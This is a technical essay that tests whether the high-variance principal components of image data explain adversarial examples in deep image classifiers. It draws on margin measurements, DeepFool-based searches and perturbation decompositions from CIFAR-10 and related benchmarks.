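# Do high-variance directions in the data explain why deep networks have adversarial examples?

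## Margins, principal components and the claim being tested

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to alter a neural network's prediction. The changed input is called an adversarial example. For example, a photograph of a deer from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each. It is therefore a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, or a point in a 3,072-dimensional space. A trained network computes a score for each class at every point in that space and predicts the class with the highest score. It labels some points near the deer "horse". Any path from the deer to those points crosses the decision boundary, the set of inputs where two classes tie for the highest score.

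In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched around each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images for the closest decision boundary of a conventionally trained network. Accuracy fell from 95% to 51% when they allowed moves of length 0.1, and to about 2% at length 0.25. A move of length 0.25, spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values, changes each value by 0.0045, or roughly one step on the 256-step scale of an ordinary image file.

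The input margin of an image is the Euclidean distance from it to the nearest decision boundary. Computing this exactly is intractable for deep networks (*Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, 2020), so researchers estimate it by searching for a nearby boundary point. A popular method, DeepFool, treats the network as linear around the current point, steps towards the boundary of that approximation, and repeats. A better search might find a closer boundary point, so a margin estimated this way is best read as an upper bound.

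A small margin means that the decision boundary is close to an image in at least one direction. In most directions it is much farther away. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) plots a slice through an image along two random directions, and the boundary in that slice is very far from the image. Fooling a typical network with random noise also takes a great deal of noise. The question is therefore what distinguishes the directions in which the boundary is close.

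Principal component analysis (PCA) finds candidate directions from the data alone. It computes the eigenvectors of the training images' covariance matrix, which records how each pair of pixel values varies together. These eigenvectors, called principal components, are perpendicular and have unit length, and the eigenvalue of each is the variance of the training data along it. PCA ranks them from most variance to least. In photographs, the highest-ranked components are broad patterns such as overall brightness, and the lowest-ranked look like fine static.

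The claim being tested is that deep networks have adversarial examples because their decision boundaries lie close to the data along high-variance principal components, which ought to matter most for telling classes apart. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists several other explanations, including the near-linearity of networks over short distances and large singular values in their weight matrices. These are properties of the trained network, but principal components depend only on the data, so if the claim were true, one could find a network's weak directions from its training data.

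### Three versions of the claim

*On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (Mouton, 2024) divides the 3,072 principal components into three bands by cumulative variance, since "high variance" has no natural cut-off. The top components explain the first 70% of the variance in the training data, the middle components explain the next 29%, and the lowest components explain the last 1%. Variance falls quickly down the ranking, so the top band contains few components and the lowest contains many.

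According to the top version of the claim, the nearest boundaries lie along the top components. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) argue something close to this in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*. In their view, networks form boundaries along discriminative features, meaning patterns that differ between classes, and hardly respond to anything else, so a small margin in a direction indicates that the direction is discriminative. If the discriminative features of photographs lie in the high-variance directions, the top version follows.

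The version of the claim about middle-ranked components comes from *Input margins can predict generalization too* (Mouton, Theunissen and Davel, 2023), which measured margins within small groups of components and attributed adversarial vulnerability partly to nearby boundaries along components ranked roughly 100 to 1,000. The version about the lowest-ranked components comes from *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (2016), which reported that adversarial images have abnormally large coefficients on those components and that the variance of these coefficients could be used to detect such images.

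Two kinds of measurement help test these versions of the claim. The first is the constrained margin, which is the distance from an image to the nearest boundary when the perturbation must stay within a chosen subspace, such as the span of components 1 to 10. The second searches for the minimal perturbation without that constraint, writes the result as a sum of principal components and compares the coefficients. If the top version is right, the top components should have the smallest constrained margins and the largest coefficients. The middle and lowest versions predict the same pattern for the middle and lowest components.

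A fair comparison needs blocks of equal size, because a larger subspace offers more ways to reach a boundary. Size also matters when adding up coefficients. A band of two thousand components can hold most of a perturbation even if each component contributes very little, in which case the lowest version of the claim holds for the total but not for the individual components.

### Variance is a stand-in for utility

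The claim's wording conflates how much the data vary along a direction with how much that direction helps with classification. Mouton and colleagues wanted to capture the second, through directions of "high utility" that they expect to be useful for characterising a dataset. They use variance to approximate utility because the top principal components give a rough linear approximation of the data manifold, the lower-dimensional set near which natural images lie. However, PCA does not use class labels, so a high-variance direction is not guaranteed to separate the classes.

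Mouton constructed a case in which the approximation fails. The first feature of each input is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the remaining features are noise unrelated to the label. A single neuron that responds only to the first feature classifies perfectly, and every input has a margin of 1. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the first feature is also the top principal component, so the constrained margin along that component is 1 as well. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10 instead, the top component is a noise direction. The classifier and the input margin are unchanged, but the boundary is now very far away along the top component (with exact components, a search in that direction would never reach it).

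Mouton thinks natural image datasets do not usually look like this, because margins measured along the top components predict test accuracy well. That is decent evidence that the top components of photographs carry useful information, but much weaker evidence that low-variance components carry none. The middle and lowest versions depend on whether they do.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues tested their account on synthetic data with one discriminative feature of size 5 and 99 noise features of standard deviation 1. The only direction useful for classification was also the direction of greatest variance, so either property could explain the small margin they found along it equally well.

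### What a linear classifier does

For a linear classifier one can work out both kinds of measurement by hand. Let a two-class classifier have weights w and score f(x) = w·x + b, with the boundary at f(x) = 0. Choose a subspace, and let the rows of a matrix P be perpendicular unit vectors that span it. A move with coefficients β along those vectors changes the score by (Pw)·β, and to reach the boundary that change has to cancel f(x). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the size of (Pw)·β is at most ‖Pw‖ times ‖β‖, with equality when β is parallel to Pw. The shortest sufficient move therefore has length

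|f(x)| / ‖Pw‖.

This is the constrained margin. The numerator is the same for every subspace, so the margin differs between subspaces only because of the weights. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues use the formula for linear classifiers. Mouton and colleagues derive a version for deep networks by replacing f with the difference between two class scores and w with the gradient of that difference. They apply it repeatedly, as DeepFool does, because a single step can land far from the boundary.

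Now split the whole input space into perpendicular blocks, for example components 1 to 10, 11 to 20 and so on. The squared length of w is the sum of its squared lengths in the blocks. Write m for the full input margin and m₁, m₂, … for the block margins, divide by f(x)², and the result is

1/m² = 1/m₁² + 1/m₂² + …

The inverse square of the full margin is the sum of the inverse squares of the block margins. The full margin therefore can never exceed the smallest block margin, and it nearly equals that margin when the others are much larger.

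The minimal unrestricted perturbation is −f(x)w/‖w‖². Its coefficient along component i has size |f(x)||wᵢ|/‖w‖² = m²/mᵢ, where m is the length of the whole perturbation and mᵢ is the margin along component i alone. The coefficient is inversely proportional to mᵢ, so a component with half the margin of another has twice the coefficient and contributes four times as much to the squared length.

So for a flat boundary, measuring constrained margins and decomposing perturbations give the same information. If two research groups use one of these methods each and disagree about which band is nearest, the disagreement must come from how they average or group their results, from their units, or from curvature.

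A small example shows how uneven the margins can be. Two equally common classes have independent, normally distributed noise along three directions, and their means are ±(2, 0.5, 0.1). The most accurate weights divide each component of the positive mean by the noise variance in that direction, which gives (0.02, 0.5, 10). At the positive mean, the score is 0.04 + 0.25 + 1 = 1.29.

| | High-variance direction | Medium-variance direction | Low-variance direction |
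|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation within a class | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Class means | ±2 | ±0.5 | ±0.1 |
| Optimal weight | 0.02 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Margin from a class mean | 64.5 | 2.58 | 0.129 |
| The same margin in standard deviations | 6.45 | 2.58 | 1.29 |
| Accuracy from this direction alone | 58% | 69% | 84% |

The full margin is about 0.129, almost the same as the margin along the low-variance direction, which accounts for 99.75% of the squared length of the minimal perturbation. This direction is also the most useful of the three, and ranking them by variance gives the reverse of their order by usefulness. The low-variance direction behaves as what researchers call a non-robust feature, a pattern that predicts the label on natural data but that a small perturbation can reverse.

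(The three directions are the principal components of the data once one subtracts each class's own mean. PCA on the pooled data, which is what Mouton and colleagues use, tilts them slightly towards the line between the class means. The margins then come to about 29, 1.4 and 0.13, in the same order.)

The data alone do not determine that order. In an appendix, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues analyse a linear classifier that starts from zero weights and takes a single step of gradient descent. Given plenty of data, its weights are proportional to the class mean, (2, 0.5, 0.1), with no division by the noise variance. On the example above, its margins from a class mean would be 2.13, 8.52 and 42.6. The nearest boundary now lies along the high-variance direction, so the top version of the claim is true of this classifier. Its full margin is 2.06, compared with 0.129 for the optimal classifier, which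 makes it much harder to fool, but it is right only 58% of the time, compared with 87% for the optimal classifier. The same dataset can support opposite versions of the claim depending on how training sets the weights, so testing the claim requires measurements on real networks.

### Pixels or standard deviations

The margins in the fourth row of the table are Euclidean distances. The row below gives each margin divided by the standard deviation of the data along its direction. The order stays the same, but the ratio between the largest and smallest margin drops from 500 to 5. After this rescaling, the boundary is 1.14 units from a class mean. The low-variance direction accounts for 78% of the squared length of the shortest path to the boundary, the medium one for 19% and the high-variance one for 3%.

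This follows from the formulas. With optimal weights, the Euclidean margin along a direction is f(x) times the noise variance divided by the class mean. The variance-scaled margin, measured in standard deviations, is f(x) divided by the ratio of class mean to noise, which is a fair measure of how useful the direction is by itself. Variance-scaled margins therefore track usefulness, while Euclidean margins contain an extra factor of the standard deviation. If all three directions were equally useful, their variance-scaled margins would be equal, but their Euclidean margins would still be in the ratio 100 to 10 to 1, with the nearest boundary along the direction of least variance. Measuring margins in Euclidean distance thus builds in some support for the lowest version of the claim.

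Adversarial examples worry people because the change to the pixels is small, and Euclidean distance is still a reasonable, if crude, measure of that. Variance-scaled distance instead measures how unusual a change is compared with the ordinary differences between images. Mouton and colleagues remark that restricting a search to chosen components already amounts to adopting a new distance metric, and they leave open what conditions a good metric would have to satisfy.

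Units also affect how to interpret the oldest evidence. *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* whitened its images first, which means dividing each principal-component coefficient by the standard deviation along that component. A push of 0.1 along each direction of the example becomes 0.01, 0.1 and 1 after whitening. A perturbation that is equally large along every component in pixel units will therefore look concentrated on the low-ranked ones. The detector can still work, because clean images are whitened too, but its success does not show that perturbations are larger along low-ranked components in pixel units.

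Variance-scaled margins give an argument against the top version without an experiment. Ordinary variation along a component shifts a linear classifier's score, and the shift is large if the margin along that component is only about one standard deviation. With independent normal noise, a linear classifier that is right 95% of the time must have a margin of at least 1.6 within-class standard deviations along every component, measured from a class mean. The Euclidean margin must therefore be large along the top components, where the standard deviation is large. A deep network could escape this argument by bending its boundary around the data, so the argument doesn't settle the question, but it shifts the burden of proof to anyone defending the top version.

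### Where curvature breaks the agreement

Suppose an image lies at the origin of a plane and the boundary is the curve y = 1 − x²/4. The nearest boundary point is (0, 1), so the minimal perturbation runs entirely along y and has a coefficient of zero along x. Yet a search restricted to x meets the boundary at a distance of 2. Given constrained margins of 1 and 2, the formulas for a flat boundary would predict a full margin of 0.89 and a coefficient along x half as large as the one along y. The decomposition reflects the boundary at its nearest point, whereas a constrained search may reach a distant and quite different part of it. A boundary that bends away from the image causes the opposite error, because the flat formula may predict a moderate margin for a block in which the boundary is very distant or absent.

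Real boundaries bend. Paiton and colleagues computed curvatures for 50 images and found that, at every boundary point they examined, the boundary bent towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. In conventionally trained networks, the average curvature tended to be away from the image. They also found evidence of bending without computing curvature. After finding the nearest boundary to an image, they looked for the nearest one in a perpendicular direction, then in a direction perpendicular to both, and so on up to 50 directions. In the tenth direction, the boundary was still within 0.25 of about nine images in ten. A linear classifier with ten classes has only nine flat boundaries around any image, and each exact step of this search eliminates at least one of them, so the search would find no boundary in a tenth direction.

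It is hard to say in advance how much this matters for principal components. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* cites earlier findings that boundaries near natural images are flat in most directions and curved in very few. The linear formulas should therefore be reasonably accurate over short distances and least reliable for blocks whose boundary is far away.

### How near is near? The random-subspace baseline

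Suppose a search restricted to components 1 to 10 finds the boundary at a distance of 4, while the full margin is 0.25. A search restricted to any ten directions in the 3,072-dimensional space would have to go much further than an unrestricted one, so judging whether 4 is large requires comparing it with the distance found in a random ten-dimensional subspace.

For a linear classifier the answer takes a few lines. Let the input space have D dimensions and the subspace S. It makes no difference whether the weights are fixed and the subspace random or the other way round, so fix the subspace as the first S coordinates and let w point in a random direction. Scaled to unit length, w has D squared coordinates that sum to 1. By symmetry each averages 1/D, so the first S of them sum to S/D on average. Hence ‖Pw‖ is about √(S/D) times ‖w‖, and the constrained margin is about √(D/S) times the full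 margin. (Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues print this factor upside down, as √(S/D), though their measurements go the right way.)

With D = 3,072 and S = 10, the factor is 17.5, and a full margin of 0.25 becomes about 4.4. The distance of 4 in the components above is therefore no larger than expected by chance. For a single random direction, the factor is 55 and the distance is nearly 14, which explains how a network can be robust to random noise even when a boundary lies 0.25 away. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) derives this square-root dependence on dimension for linear classifiers.

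Nine in ten random ten-dimensional subspaces in this example give a margin between about 3.2 and 7.0, so a baseline should average over many draws. The figure of 4.4 also assumes pixel values between 0 and 1. Mouton and colleagues normalise their data first, so their distances can't be compared with 4.4 until both are on the same scale.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that the same factor holds approximately for curved boundaries if the curvature is small enough. This condition is strict. For ten dimensions out of 3,072, the radius of curvature must be more than 1,500 times the distance to the boundary. Their experiments are more persuasive than the proof. They compared measured margins with the √(D/S) prediction for four image classifiers, on 1,000 images each, with subspaces as small as a hundredth of the input dimension. The average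 ratio of measured to predicted margin stayed between 1.00 and 1.10, and was highest for the CIFAR-10 network in the smallest subspaces. Ten dimensions out of 3,072 is a smaller fraction, about one in 307, so the baseline for blocks of that size is an extrapolation, and the drift in the CIFAR-10 ratios suggests that it may be slightly low.

A constrained margin well below the baseline means that the boundary is closer along those components than expected by chance, and one well above it means that the boundary is further away. Because inverse squared margins add, a margin above the baseline limits what we can infer about the other components. If a network had no boundary along its top ten components, the other 3,062 would have to make up the difference, but their typical block margin would shrink by less than 0.2%. A distant boundary along the top components is therefore evidence against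 the top version of the claim, but not evidence for either of the other two.

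## Margins measured inside principal-component subspaces

Mouton and colleagues wanted to predict how accurately a network will classify new images from only its parameters and training data, not to explain adversarial examples. The input margin, which is the distance from a training image to the decision boundary, often fails as a predictor for deep networks. A larger margin should mean better accuracy, because new images that differ slightly from the training images should then fall on the same side of the boundary. But adversarial training, which means training on perturbed images, pushes the boundary away from the data and can still lower accuracy on ordinary test images.

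Mouton and colleagues' explanation is that the nearest boundary tends to lie in a direction along which natural images do not vary. They take an example from Stutz and colleagues, who study perturbations that leave the data manifold. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the border pixels are black in every training image. A network that changes its prediction when someone brightens the border has a small input margin, but no test image has a bright border, so the network's test accuracy doesn't suffer. Mouton and colleagues therefore look for the boundary only along directions in which the training images vary a lot, which they take to have high utility.

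They plot the variance along each principal component and keep only the components up to the elbow, where the steep initial drop levels off. This leaves 5 of the 3,072 components for CIFAR-10 and between 3 and 8 for the other datasets.

### How the search works

Mouton and colleagues compute constrained margins with a modified DeepFool. The search starts at an image that the network classifies correctly, and goes as follows:

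1. For every other class, compute the gap between the score of the correct class and the score of that class, along with the gradient of the gap with respect to the pixels.
2. Project each gradient onto the chosen components. For CIFAR-10 this turns 3,072 numbers into 5.
3. Divide each gap by the length of its projected gradient. The result estimates how far away that class's boundary is within the subspace. Pick the class with the smallest estimate.
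4. Convert the shortest move to that boundary back into pixels, and take a quarter of it.
5. Clip the image, which means resetting any pixel value outside the range found in the dataset to the nearest permitted value.
6. Measure the distance from the original image and the remaining gap to the closest rival class. Stop if the gap has not shrunk, if the distance has changed by less than a set tolerance, or after 100 steps. Otherwise go back to the beginning.

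(As printed in the published paper, the move in step 4 has the wrong sign and would widen the gap. The derivation in the appendix of Mouton's thesis has the right one.)

The original DeepFool takes the whole move each time and stops as soon as the prediction changes. It does not clip, and it cannot step back after overshooting the boundary. Mouton tested the modified version on ten CIFAR-10 networks with 500 images each, without restricting the search to any components. Quarter steps led to closer boundary points than full steps or a general-purpose constrained optimiser did. The searches usually end after 2 to 10 steps, so measuring 5,000 images takes a minute or two per network on one graphics processor.

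Clipping can move the search slightly outside the subspace. The move in step 4 stays within the chosen components, but clipping resets only the pixels that exceed their limits, and this change generally has nonzero coefficients on the remaining components too. The search can then reach the boundary partly by moving in directions it was supposed to exclude. This does not matter when the boundary is so close that few pixels hit their limits, but it matters more when the boundary is far away, as it often is in a small subspace.

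The stopping rule also introduces an error. If the boundary is flat, each step covers a quarter of the remaining distance, so each step is three quarters as long as the one before. When a step falls below the tolerance, the reported distance is between three and four tolerances too short. With a tolerance of 0.01, a true margin of 0.1 is reported as about 0.07. Mouton ran into this problem with networks trained on CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. These networks take pixel values from 0 to 1, and their input margins are about a tenth as large as those of networks trained on standardised pixels. At a tolerance of 0.01, the unrestricted searches stopped well short of the boundary, and Mouton concluded that the resulting distances should not count as margins. The published paper and the thesis both use a tolerance of 0.001 for these networks.

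### Predicting test accuracy

The test bed was Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning, a competition at the NeurIPS 2020 conference. It supplies 550 trained image classifiers in eight groups, called tasks, which are numbered 1 to 9 with no Task 3. Networks in the same task share a dataset and an architecture type but differ in settings such as depth, width and batch size. All of them classify at least 99% of their training images correctly, so training accuracy does not predict which ones will do well on new images. Entrants had to rank the networks in each task without seeing the test data.

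For each network, Mouton and colleagues averaged the margin over 5,000 correctly classified training images, or as many as the smaller datasets allowed. They then ranked the networks by average margin and compared that ranking with the ranking by test accuracy. Their measure was Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of network pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders.

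| Task | Dataset | Networks | Test accuracy | Components used | Correlation, constrained margin | Correlation, input margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CIFAR-10 | 96 | 67–86% | 5 | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| 2 | SVHN (house numbers) | 54 | 70–95% | 3 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| 4 | CINIC-10 | 96 | 54–68% | 5 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| 5 | CINIC-10 | 64 | 25–67% | 5 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| 6 | Oxford Flowers | 96 | 58–74% | 8 | 0.80 | −0.14 |
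| 7 | Oxford Pets | 48 | 45–52% | 3 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| 8 | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 64 | 90–94% | 4 | 0.60 | −0.12 |
| 9 | CIFAR-10, augmented | 32 | 84–93% | 5 | 0.81 | 0.16 |
| Average | | | | | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.66 means that the constrained margin orders 83% of pairs correctly. The input margin's correlation of 0.24 corresponds to 62%. Margins measured at the first hidden layer, a more established predictor, have an average correlation of 0.51. Constrained margins also beat the best earlier method on the four tasks the organisers had held back, by 27.3 to 24.2 on the competition's own scoring.

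The two averages come from different solvers. Mouton and colleagues used the single-step linear estimate for the input margin because it predicted accuracy better than DeepFool did. Constrained margins still do better when both margins use the same solver. In Mouton's thesis, constrained margins average 0.58 and input margins 0.24 with the single-step estimate, compared with 0.66 and 0.19 with DeepFool. DeepFool's iterative search helps constrained margins in particular, probably because the boundary is far away within a handful of components, and a linear estimate is least reliable at that distance.

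These results concern generalization (accuracy on unaltered test images), not robustness. A network can have distant boundaries along the five top components and still be easy to fool along the other 3,067. The table suggests that generalization and robustness are largely separate, since the input margin is a measure of robustness and its correlation with test accuracy ranges from clearly positive to slightly negative. Mouton found no general rule relating the two.

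Mouton and colleagues suggested that training networks to have large constrained margins might improve generalization. *Margin-based regularization for deep neural networks* (2025), a master's dissertation from the same university, tests that idea on CIFAR-10. It adapts two existing margin-enlarging training methods to enlarge constrained margins instead. Neither accuracy nor robustness improved. If the nearest boundaries lay along the top components, pushing them away should have made the networks harder to fool, so the result counts somewhat against the top version of the claim. The result would be unsurprising if the boundaries along those components were already far away, since distant boundaries hardly affect the full margin. The training may also have failed to enlarge the constrained margins much.

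### Ten components at a time

Mouton and colleagues tested whether searching in any five dimensions, instead of all 3,072, would improve the predictions. Using 5,000 training images per network, they compared blocks of ten consecutive principal components, starting with components 1 to 10 and moving down the ranking. The correlation between margin and test accuracy was highest for the first block and declined after it, eventually becoming negative for the CIFAR-10 networks of Task 1.

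In the first version of the paper, from 2023, they also plotted the margins themselves, averaged over all the networks in Task 4. The mean margin was largest for the first few blocks and then fell rapidly. From this they inferred the middle version of the claim, that nearby boundaries along components 100 to 1,000 partly cause adversarial examples.

Beyond rank 1,000, the mean distance rose again. The paper attributes this rise to the solver's trouble finding boundary points within the permitted pixel range. It draws no conclusions about the lowest-ranked components, which make up two thirds of the input dimensions.

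The later versions dropped both the curve and the inference. When Mouton and colleagues published the paper in March 2024, they showed only the rank correlations for each block and replaced Task 4 with Task 6, the Oxford Flowers networks. They kept the warning about ranks above 1,000. In the thesis, Mouton repeated the correlation experiment for Tasks 1 and 6 with 1,000 images per network and added a baseline of ten components chosen at random, averaged over ten draws. The first blocks predicted accuracy far better than the random sets. Later blocks did worse than the random sets on Task 1 and about equally well on Task 6. Mouton also enlarged the subspace step by step, starting from the top-ranked components, and the correlation fell towards that of the ordinary input margin as the subspace grew.

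The random baseline supports using top components to predict accuracy, but it doesn't show whether a boundary is near, because Mouton reported only its correlations and not the mean margins used to compute them. Another weakness is that, on average, between six and seven of ten randomly chosen components rank below the first 1,000, where the solver has difficulty.

### How much the curve can support

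The curve is good evidence against the version of the claim about the top components, at least for these networks, because the boundaries were farthest away in the first block. Pictures in the thesis also support this conclusion. For a CIFAR-10 network, the boundary points that Mouton found without restrictions look identical to the original photographs, while those found along the top five components have blacked-out areas or visibly different colours. On Fashion-MNIST, a pair of trousers gained the faint outline of a shoe and was classified as an "ankle boot". People don't usually call images with such obvious changes adversarial examples.

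The middle version is much harder to infer from the curve. The fall shows that boundaries are nearer along the middle blocks than along the top ones, but not that they are nearer than expected by chance. Testing that requires a comparison with the random-subspace baseline, which is 17.5 times the full margin for a flat boundary and ten of 3,072 dimensions. The table below gives the margin of a ten-component block, in multiples of the full margin, for three hypothetical networks with flat boundaries.

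| The score responds equally along | Ranks 1–100 | Ranks 101–1,000 | Ranks 1,001–3,072 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All components | 17.5 | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| All components except the top 100 | No boundary | 17.2 | 17.2 |
| Components 101–1,000 only | No boundary | 9.5 | No boundary |

For both of the lower two networks, a plot that ends at rank 1,000 would show a distant boundary at first and a much nearer one afterwards. But only the network in the last row is especially weak in the middle of the ranking. The other network ignores the top 100 components, and the boundary is about as far away within its middle blocks as within random ones. Telling the two networks apart requires dividing the block margins by the full margin, and the resulting ratios differ by less than a factor of two.

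Even in the last row, the boundary within a middle block is almost ten times as far away as the nearest boundary overall. If the full margin is 0.1, roughly the typical value for the CIFAR-10 network that Paiton and colleagues studied, moving 9.5 times that far changes each pixel value by about four steps out of 256 on average. A perturbation confined to ten middle components could therefore still produce an adversarial example, but an attacker who can combine components from different blocks has no reason to stay inside one.

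Some of the drop in margin may also come from measuring in pixels, which favours low-variance directions. Dividing each block's margin by the standard deviation along its components would show how much of the drop remains.

The curve comes only from Task 4, which is arguably an unhelpful choice because restricting the search to the top components made little difference there. The correlation was 0.66 with the restriction and 0.63 without it. Mouton and colleagues also computed block margins for Tasks 1 and 6, but they published only the correlations. It is unclear how finely they sampled the ranking. Their two example blocks are components 1 to 10 and 100 to 109, so they may have skipped 11 to 99, which would make it hard to say where the margin starts to fall. Averaging over images also gives most weight to those with very distant boundaries, so the mean margin can fall a long way even if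 the margin for a typical image changes little.

The stopping tolerance is a smaller concern. The first version of the paper seems to have used 0.01 for every task, judging by the correlation between the unrestricted DeepFool margin and test accuracy on Task 4, which was 0.22 there and 0.64 in the thesis. For a flat boundary, a tolerance of 0.01 would make each block's average margin 0.03 to 0.04 too small. With a full margin of 0.1, a typical ten-component block has a margin of about 1.75, so the error would be around 2%.

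The pixel limits are a more serious problem. A search that fails to reach the boundary still returns the distance to the point with the smallest remaining score gap. Unless one removes these cases, the average includes distances that are not margins, and it includes more of them when the boundary is farther away. An appendix to the first version shows that clipping matters even for the top components. Without clipping, the average correlation with test accuracy drops from 0.66 to 0.64, and on Fashion-MNIST from 0.60 to 0.47, while the results for unrestricted margins barely change.

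Paiton and colleagues instead require their optimiser's solutions to satisfy both the pixel range and the permitted directions. When they sampled random directions within the subspaces they had found, they counted only boundary points inside the pixel range. For the conventionally trained network, they found such a point in at least 40% of the directions. Reporting this percentage for each block of principal components would show the rank at which the Task 4 curve stops measuring margins.

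The rise in margin beyond rank 1,000 may be real. If a network hardly responds to fine-grained noise, its boundaries along any ten of the lowest-ranked components would be very distant, and a solver would run into the pixel limits as Mouton and colleagues describe. This would fit the middle version of the claim, but the lowest components could still play a large role together. There are about 207 blocks of ten beyond rank 1,000. If each had a flat boundary 30 times as far away as the nearest one overall, together they would account for 23% of the squared length of the minimal perturbation. Mouton also decomposes unrestricted perturbations in the thesis, which avoids the difficulty because the search does not have to stay inside those components.

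The first version drew an inference about modern deep networks in general from small networks. Those in the benchmark have between 2 and 12 layers, and the most accurate network in Task 4 classifies 68% of test images correctly. Mouton left out larger architectures such as residual networks because of the computation they would require. Their absence may matter less than it seems, since Paiton and colleagues found that the distance and curvature of the boundary depended far more on the training method than on architecture or test accuracy. However, they compared residual networks with each other and did not measure margins along principal components, so their result doesn't show that the block curve would look the same for a larger network.

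### The same data, different boundaries

Tasks 4 and 5 are a useful comparison because both consist of fully convolutional networks trained on CINIC-10. The principal components depend only on the data, so they are the same for both tasks. The known difference is that only the Task 4 networks used batch normalization, a technique that rescales the signals inside a network during training.

Constrained margins predict accuracy well on Task 4 (correlation 0.66) but poorly on Task 5 (0.23), where they do worse than the ordinary input margin. With the single-step estimate, the correlation peaks at between two and five components on Tasks 1, 2 and 4, but on Task 5 it keeps rising until it reaches 0.40 at 270 components. In networks without batch normalization, such as those in Task 5, the boundary's position along many lower-ranked components therefore seems to help predict how well a network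 generalizes.

Mouton could not explain the failure or check whether it recurs elsewhere. The competition's organisers had merged the normalization into the networks' other weights, which hides whether a network used it, and the organiser Mouton asked did not remember which of the remaining tasks had used it. The Task 4 curve comes from the half of this comparison in which the top components behave as expected. A block-by-block curve for Task 5 would help test whether the directions of nearby boundaries depend on the data alone, as the claim requires. If its shape differed from that of the Task 4 curve, the directions would have to depend on something else as well.

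The relation between constrained margin and test accuracy also varies with depth. On Task 1, networks with two convolutional layers follow a different trend from networks with six, so the same margin corresponds to different accuracies. The flower classifiers of Task 6, with 6, 9 or 12 layers, show a weaker form of the same split, and it also appears in Tasks 2, 4 and 9. Mouton and colleagues conclude that shallow networks model the input space differently from deep ones. The Task 4 curve averages over all 96 networks regardless of depth, so it could hide two or more curves of different shapes.

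### When variance misleads about utility

Mouton's thought experiment, with one perfectly informative feature and many noise features, also shows how much we can learn about utility from a block-by-block curve. The informative direction drops from first to last in the variance ranking once the standard deviation of the noise exceeds 1.

If the noise is larger than that, the classifier has no boundary along any principal component except the last, lowest-variance one, where the margin is 1. That direction is the only useful one, and a classifier without a boundary there could do no better than guess. Someone who took variance as a guide to utility would wrongly conclude that the classifier has a weak spot in a useless direction.

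The fall in the Task 4 curve is open to the same misreading. Nearby boundaries along components 100 to 1,000 might mean that the networks rely on patterns of little value, as Mouton and colleagues suppose, or that those components help to tell the classes apart. The negative correlations on Task 1 give some reason to consider the second possibility, because they mean that the more accurate CIFAR-10 networks tend to have closer boundaries along the later blocks. That would be odd if good networks had learned to ignore those components. But the more accurate networks may simply have closer boundaries in most directions, since the ordinary input margin on Task 1 also has a slightly negative correlation with accuracy when measured with DeepFool.

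In the published paper, Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that a direction's variance might not correspond to its utility, but write that their results show this does not happen in natural image datasets. In the thesis, Mouton wrote instead that it does not typically happen, which fits the evidence better, given Task 5.

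## Adversarial perturbations broken down by principal component

The block-by-block margin curve is unreliable beyond rank 1,000, where searches hit the pixel limits. Elsewhere in the thesis, Mouton avoided this problem by letting DeepFool search in every direction and then rewriting each perturbation as a sum of principal components.

Mouton took the networks with the highest, median and lowest test accuracy from each of four tasks in the competition benchmark: tasks 1 and 9 (CIFAR-10), 2 (SVHN) and 4 (CINIC-10). For each of these 12 networks, Mouton found boundary points for 10,000 images.

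### Each component's share

Let βᵢⱼ be the coefficient of image i's perturbation along component j. Mouton drops its sign and divides by the largest coefficient for that image:

bᵢⱼ = |βᵢⱼ| / maxₖ |βᵢₖ|

The share of component j is the sum of these values over all images, divided by the same sum for all components together:

shareⱼ = Σᵢ bᵢⱼ / Σₖ Σᵢ bᵢₖ

The shares add up to 1. Dividing by the largest coefficient makes them depend only on the perturbation's direction, not its length. The solver usually stops slightly short of the boundary, but this therefore matters little here.

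In all 12 networks, the top principal components (which account for 70% of the data's variance) together hold less than about 1% of the adversarial perturbation. The lowest components (1% of the variance) generally hold between 40% and 80%, and the middle components hold the remaining 20% to 60%, roughly. The share per component is highest in the middle band and small for every component in the lowest band.

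For a flat boundary, the perturbation's coefficient along a component is inversely proportional to the margin measured along only that component. The peak therefore suggests that these margins are smallest in the middle band, which fits the fall in the Task 4 curve. The smaller shares further down the ranking also suggest that the rise in margin beyond rank 1,000 was at least partly real, not just a failure of the solver.

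Some middle components have much larger shares than their neighbours. Adjacent components have almost the same variance, so variance cannot explain these spikes. The networks must be more sensitive to those directions for some other reason, perhaps their colour or their usefulness for telling classes apart.

### Comparison with an even spread

Because larger bands hold more of a perturbation by default, judging Mouton's percentages requires knowing how many components each band contains.

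*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) gives enough figures to estimate this for CIFAR-10. The first 16 components hold about 72% of the variance, so the top band has at most 16 of the 3,072 components, or 0.5%. The components after the first 512 hold about 2%, and the last 1,024 hold 0.02%. Because components are ordered by decreasing variance, the first half of those from 513 to 2,048 must hold at least half of that range's variance, which leaves at most about 1% after rank 1,280. The 99% mark therefore lies between rank 512 and roughly rank 1,300.

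| Band | Share of variance | Share of perturbation, all four tasks | Share under an even spread, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 70% | Under about 1% | At most 0.5% |
| Middle | 29% | Roughly 20–60% | 16–42% |
| Lowest | 1% | 40–80% | 58–83% |

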